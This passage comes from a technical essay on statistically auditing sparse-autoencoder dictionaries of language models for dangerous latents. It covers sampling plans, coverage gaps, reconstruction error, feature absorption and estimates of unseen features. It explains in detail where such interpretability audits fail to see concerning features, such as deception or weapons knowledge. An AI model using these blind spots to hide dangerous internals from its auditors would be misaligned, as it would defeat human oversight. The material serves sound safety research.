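The regulation also calls for at least 90% confidence where a country's control systems are unreliable, but allows 60% where they are highly reliable. If 50 draws contain no errors, the zero-hit formula limits errors to 1.8% of spending at 60% confidence and 5.8% at 95%. The lower standard relies on evidence about the control systems from outside the sample, and an auditor of a dictionary has no comparable evidence.

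A machine's labels can also guide the draws. Shekhar, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement*, study audits in which an AI system scores each transaction for likely misstatement. They show that the ideal probability of drawing a transaction is proportional to its value multiplied by its true fraction of error. That fraction is unknown before the audit, so they use the AI's score instead when it is guaranteed to be close. In their simulations, this narrowed the intervals and reduced the number of transactions to audit.

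The guarantee is unrealistic for a dictionary, where the main worry is that the machine will score a concerning latent near zero. For scores of unknown quality, Shekhar and colleagues draw items by value alone and use the scores to reduce the estimate's random error. The method uses the audited items to set how much weight the scores get, and its intervals remain valid even if the scores are useless.

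### A complete plan for 12 million latents

Before drawing any samples, the auditor fixes the dictionary, the definition of "concerning", the body of text and the sample sizes. A language model then gives every live latent a danger score. Suppose 100 latents are active on more than a quarter of tokens, a threshold just below the selection interval for the remaining activity. People read these and the 900 others with the highest danger scores, and sample the rest.

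| Group | Latents | Inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Active on more than a quarter of tokens | 100 | All 100 |
| Highest danger scores | 900 | All 900 |
| Common | 1 million | 167 uniform draws |
| Medium | 5 million | 833 uniform draws |
| Rare | 6 million | 1,000 uniform draws |
| Common, medium and rare together | 12 million | 1,000 frequency-weighted draws |

The auditor also hides 100 concerning latents in the reading list, including some that the machine had cleared. Reading the whole list takes one person about four months at ten minutes per latent.

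The permitted error of 5% has three parts: 1% for labeller sensitivity, 2% for the uniform draws and 2% for the weighted ones. Suppose the readers flag 81 of the planted latents and nothing else. Their sensitivity is then at least 70% with 99% confidence, if the planted latents are representative. The uniform draws limit prevalence to

(1 − 0.02^(1/2000)) / 0.7 ≈ 0.28%

or about 33,500 latents. This also covers any that the readers missed among the 1,000 they read in full, since the worst case puts every concerning latent in the sampled groups.

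The same formula gives a limit of 0.56% for the weighted draws, but one wrong label can affect several draws. Allowing for this raises the limit to 0.67% of the activity outside the two groups read in full.

The plan should also state what happens if the sample is not clean. One confirmed hit among the 2,000 uniform draws, for example, would raise the first limit to about 50,000 latents. If there are no hits at all, the auditor can write:

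"With 95% confidence, at most 33,500 of the 12 million live latents in this dictionary meet the attached definition of 'concerning'. Concerning latents outside the 1,000 read in full account for at most 0.67% of activations on the audited text. Both limits assume that the readers recognise real concerning latents at least as reliably as the planted ones."

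## Features the dictionary does not contain

If a model has a feature for a particular nerve agent but the dictionary has no latent for it, a uniform draw cannot select that feature. A weighted or stratified draw cannot select it either, because these designs only change how often the auditor draws the latents that exist. An auditor who read the whole dictionary would also miss it. Survey statisticians call this problem undercoverage, and it also occurs when a telephone poll misses people who have no telephone.

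Let r be the share of the model's features that have a latent. For simplicity, assume that each of them has exactly one and that every latent matches a feature. If at most a share p of the latents are concerning, the share of the model's features that are concerning is at most

rp + (1 − r)

If at most p = 0.3% of the dictionary's features are concerning and the dictionary contains r = 60% of the model's features, up to about 40% of the model's features could be concerning, because every missing feature could be. Inspecting more latents lowers p but doesn't change the share of features that are missing. Without a full list of the model's features, the evidence about r is indirect.

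### Concepts that Claude 3 Sonnet knew

Templeton and colleagues checked whether their dictionaries had latents for concepts the model clearly knew. They gave Claude 3 Sonnet a phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", took the five most active latents at the last token, and had the model explain what each one responded to. A person then judged whether any explanation singled out the concept. "Mid-20th century physicists such as Richard Feynman" would have been too broad to count, but "especially Richard Feynman" would have been just specific enough.

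Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them, but the researchers found latents in the largest dictionary for only about 60% of the 32 boroughs and found none for the other 13 or so. The test could have missed a latent that ranked sixth or had a poor explanation, so coverage may be somewhat higher.

A further test covered chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 concepts in each category. Concepts common in the training text usually had a latent, and rare ones usually did not. In all three dictionaries, a concept was more likely than not to have a latent once its frequency passed a threshold slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. For the largest dictionary, that threshold is roughly one mention in 12 million tokens.

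By this rule, capturing a concept that appears once in a billion tokens requires a dictionary with about a billion live latents, 85 times as many as the largest one had. At a minute per latent, one person working full time would take 8,300 years to read them all. The training text might also have to grow 85-fold, if each concept must appear in it a fixed number of times. Yet such a concept would appear a thousand times a day in a service that processes a trillion tokens daily.

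A feature's frequency in the dictionary's training text can also differ greatly from its frequency in use. Templeton and colleagues trained their dictionaries on text that resembled Claude's pretraining data and included no conversations in the finished model's chat format. A feature for how the assistant handles a suspicious request could be active every day in deployment but almost never in that text. Smith and colleagues suspected a similar gap in Google's published dictionaries for its Gemma chat models. These dictionaries had been trained on pretraining text formatted as user prompts, without any model replies. After further training on real chats, the best single latent detected harmful intent considerably better.

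Choosing the training text to suit the audit should therefore help. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compared dictionaries trained on clinical text with Google's general-purpose ones, and found that the general ones missed more of the structure that a dictionary could in principle have represented. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) found that dictionaries trained on web text missed usable structure in code, most clearly in its whitespace. An auditor worried about chemical weapons could add chemistry papers to the training text, but this only works for dangers the auditor has thought of.

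### Tests with known answers

With artificial data, researchers can choose the features and then count how many a dictionary recovers. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as the features. They built each artificial activation by adding an average of 20 of these directions at varying strengths. They then trained autoencoders with 3,200 latents, 20 active at a time, so a perfect dictionary was possible. They counted a feature as recovered if its cosine similarity with some latent's direction was above 0.8.

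When the features had very unequal frequencies, as they seem to in language models, all four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the features and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent. With 32 dangerous features among the 3,200 and 9% recovery, a person who read every latent would find about three of the dangerous ones if danger were unrelated to frequency, and probably none if they were all rare.

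These percentages do not carry over directly to real models, whose features are related in many ways. The artificial features were independent and had no hierarchy. The results also depended on the type of autoencoder. When all the features were equally frequent, a TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them, while a BatchTopK autoencoder recovered three out of 3,200. It is safer to conclude that a dictionary can explain most of the variance and still miss most of the features, especially the rare ones.

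Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) made the artificial data more realistic in *SynthSAEBench*. Their 16,384 features have unequal frequencies, some tend to occur together, and 10,880 of them belong to hierarchies such as animal, dog and golden retriever. They recommend training dictionaries with only 4,096 latents because real dictionaries are also smaller than the number of features in the model. At least three-quarters of the features therefore cannot have a latent of their own.

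Each latent's score is its F1 at detecting the feature it matched best. F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and is 1 for a perfect detector. The best type of autoencoder averaged about 0.88, while linear probes trained with the correct answers averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features. The 0.88 is an average over latents, so it leaves out the features that no latent matched.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe the benchmark as a lower-bound test. Every feature in it is a linear direction, which is what sparse autoencoders were designed for, so a method that fails on it is unlikely to work on a real model. They also acknowledge that nobody knows how many features a real model has or how strongly those features are correlated, and that real networks may have properties nobody has thought to simulate.

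Models trained on board games are a test case between artificial data and language models, because they learn their own representations but researchers know the position on the board at every move. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, reports chess results from Karvonen and colleagues, who scored how well the best single latent detected each property of the board and averaged the scores. The best dictionaries reached 0.48, compared with 0.98 for linear probes and 0.11 for dictionaries trained on a model with random weights. The dictionaries captured some of the model's information about the board, but much of it had no good latent.

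### Why variance explained is not a share of features

The largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues replaced the MLP activations of a one-layer model with the autoencoder's reconstruction and kept 79% of the improvement in prediction that the MLP block provides. Neither figure measures the share of the model's features that the dictionary contains.

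A feature contributes to the variance roughly in proportion to how often it is active times the square of its strength. Suppose a model has ten features that are each active on 10% of tokens and 1,000 that are each active on one token in 100,000, all equally strong and at right angles. A dictionary with only the ten common features would explain about 99% of the variance but contain about 1% of the features. The figure for prediction has the same weakness because it is an average over tokens, so a feature that matters on one token in a billion barely affects it.

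The figures can also overstate how much the dictionary misses. The penalty on activity in some autoencoders makes latents weaker than they should be. If every latent had the right direction but only 60% of the right strength, the reconstruction would miss 16% of the variance even though no features were missing from the dictionary.

Variance is also a poor guide to behaviour. In an experiment the survey describes, Gurnee and colleagues split a model's representation of a concept into a part closely tied to the words the model might produce and a remainder. The first part held only 6 to 7% of the variance. When they swapped it for the corresponding part of a second concept, the second concept appeared among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with only 5% when they swapped the remainder.

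### What the reconstruction error contains

Part of the reconstruction error can be predicted from the original activation, so an auditor has less reason to ignore it than if it were random noise. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) fitted a linear formula that predicts the error from the activation, using about 247,000 activations from each of several Gemma and Llama models. The formula accounted for 15 to 72% of the variation in the error, depending on the dictionary. A similar formula for the size of the error accounted for 70 to 95% of the variation in size.

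This predictability suggests that the autoencoder mostly fails to learn whole regions of the activation space. In the middle layers the researchers studied most closely, the predictable part of the error shrank as dictionaries grew, while the unpredictable part stayed about the same size. They inferred that features still missing from the dictionary are mainly in the predictable part. When they trained new autoencoders on each part separately, the one trained on the unpredictable part reconstructed its target less well and produced less interpretable latents. The unpredictable part may contain few missing features, but both parts worsened the model's predictions in proportion to their size.

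Simply making dictionaries larger may not remove the error. The survey gives the curve that Engels and colleagues fitted for one layer of Gemma 2 9B, where the unexplained share of the variance in a dictionary of d latents is

0.186 + 2.708 × d^(−0.317)

This comes to about 22% for a million latents and 19% for a billion, although a billion is far outside the range they measured. By Templeton and colleagues' rule, growing the dictionary that much would add latents for concepts a thousand times rarer. Hundreds of millions of new latents could therefore improve the reconstruction by only three percentage points.

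In an effect-weighted audit, the auditor could include the error as an item in the population. Nobody can label it, so it would count as concerning under the cautious rule for unreadable latents. Ameisen and colleagues used a related kind of dictionary with ten million latents to trace how strongly each component of an 18-layer model influenced the output. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, 39% of the influence passed through the error. If an audit used that measure, a clean sample of 1,000 latents would show only that the concerning share is at most about 39%, instead of 0.3%.

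### Latents that miss part of their concept

A latent for a concept can fail to activate on some examples of that concept. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a latent in a Gemma 2 2B dictionary that seemed to detect words starting with S. It was active on most such words but not on "short", even though the model could spell it. A latent specific to "short" was active instead. Removing that latent made the model much worse at naming the first letter, but removing it had no significant effect if they first took the "starts with S" direction out of it.

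They call this feature absorption and trace it to the training objective. Let **a** and **b** be perpendicular directions of length 1 for "starts with S" and "short". The activation for the word "short" is **a** + **b**. A dictionary with one latent for each direction uses both latents to reconstruct it, for a total activity of 2. If the second latent's direction is **a** + **b** instead, that latent can reconstruct the word alone, with an activity of 1 (or 1.41 if directions must have length 1). Both reconstructions are perfect, so the penalty on activity favours the second dictionary, in which the "starts with S" latent is inactive on "short". This happens whenever one feature occurs only together with a broader one.

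Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and it was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. Their measurements cover only first-letter spelling and depend on thresholds they chose by inspecting the data. Nobody appears to have measured absorption for deception, but the same incentive would apply. Every forged invoice is a deception, so a latent for forged invoices could absorb the deception direction and leave the general deception latent inactive on them. The general latent's activation frequency would then understate how often the model represents deception, and a frequency-weighted sample would give that latent too little weight.

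Tian and colleagues measured such gaps without needing to know their cause. Of 1,347 latents with good explanations, 82 activated on at most half of the new passages written to resemble their examples, and 23 on at most a fifth. Poorly written passages probably didn't cause the failures, since people who compared 62 of the failed passages with the latents' real examples rated 79% indistinguishable, close to the 83% for genuine examples. So only about 6% of these latents were badly unreliable, but the share could be higher in a whole dictionary because the researchers had filtered the latents first.

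DeepMind's work on harmful intent is the closest of these tests to a safety audit. Smith and colleagues had found that a linear probe beat both single latents and groups of them. They also trained a probe on the reconstruction, which contains everything the latents jointly preserve. On unfamiliar kinds of prompt, this probe scored 0.048 lower than the nearly perfect probe on the original activations. The gap was 0.039 after they trained the dictionary further on chats. On familiar kinds of prompt, it was below 0.003. So the dictionary preserved most of the information about harmful intent, but the reconstruction error contained some of what was needed to detect unfamiliar attacks.

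### Concepts spread over several latents

A dictionary can represent a concept without giving it its own latent. Templeton and colleagues point out that latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. The boroughs without their own latents may be represented this way, and so may harmful intent, which a handful of latents detected much better than one did. If so, the 60% figure underestimates how much the dictionary captures.

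This is a good reply to the claim that the dictionary has lost the information, but it does not solve the problem for a sample of single latents. An auditor who draws "large non-capital city" or "in New York state" will correctly label either one harmless, and so would always miss a dangerous concept made up of two such latents. Sampling pairs is impractical, because 12 million latents form 72 trillion pairs.

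Sampling whole tokens is more promising, but the auditor has to recognise a dangerous combination among as many as 300 latents. The auditor can also find only combinations that occur in the sampled text. The definition of "concerning" would also have to cover combinations from the start.

### Estimating unseen features

Ecologists have long estimated how many species they have not yet seen. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) explains that they base these estimates on the species they have seen only once. If a survey keeps turning up new species like these, many others are probably still missing. Bradley Efron and Ronald Thisted used the same reasoning to estimate how many words Shakespeare knew but never used.

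An auditor could treat dictionaries trained from different seeds as separate surveys of the same model. Each dictionary contains many features, so the suitable version is the one that Ayed, Battiston and colleagues (2019), in *A Good-Turing estimator for feature allocation models*, developed for observations that can each have several features. If K₁ features have appeared in exactly one of n observations, the expected number of new features in the next observation is estimated as

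K₁ / n

No published study appears to have applied this method to sparse autoencoders, but Paulo and Belrose's nine dictionaries for Pythia-160M allow a rough calculation. About 11,500 latents in each dictionary, or 35%, had no counterpart in the other eight. If every such latent is a separate feature, K₁ is about 103,000. Dividing this by nine gives about 11,500 latents that a tenth dictionary should contain and the first nine lack, which an ecologist would take as evidence that the survey was far from complete.

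However, two autoencoders can divide the same activations into different features, whereas an animal's species doesn't depend on who catches it. Gerasimov and colleagues showed this with artificial data, where dictionaries from different seeds recovered the region of space that held the known features but not the individual features. Many of the 11,500 new latents could therefore redescribe features that the earlier dictionaries already covered, which would make the estimate too high.

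The estimate of the number of missing features could also be far too low. Dictionaries that differ only in their seed have the same size and training text, so a feature too rare for one is probably too rare for all of them. Engels and colleagues found that even dictionaries of different sizes reconstruct the same tokens poorly. If a million features each had a one-in-a-million chance of getting a latent in any run, nine runs would find about nine of them, and the auditor would have almost no sign of the others. The method therefore cannot give an upper limit on the number of missing features without an assumption about how rare they can be.

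Ecologists also look for the point at which further searching stops turning up new species. Nobody has found such a point for sparse autoencoders, but Bushnaq and colleagues report something like it for a method that breaks down a model's weights instead of its activations. According to the survey, when they allowed between half and four times their usual number of components in a small language model, the number in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000. In related dictionaries of activations, the number of live latents kept growing with dictionary size. The stable count is encouraging, but it does not prove that the list is complete, because the researchers still found combinations of supposedly unimportant components whose removal changed the output drastically.

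A more reliable approach is to start from a list made without the dictionary, as Templeton and colleagues did with the boroughs. Suppose an auditor has a list of 5,000 hazardous substances and methods that the model demonstrably knows about. The auditor draws 300 at random and checks whether each has a latent that reliably responds to it. If all 300 have one, the zero-hit bound on the share of the list without a latent is 1%. If 120 lack one, the same proportion as for the boroughs, the missing share is probably between 34% and 46%. This estimate of r is valid for the list but does not extend to dangers that nobody has listed.
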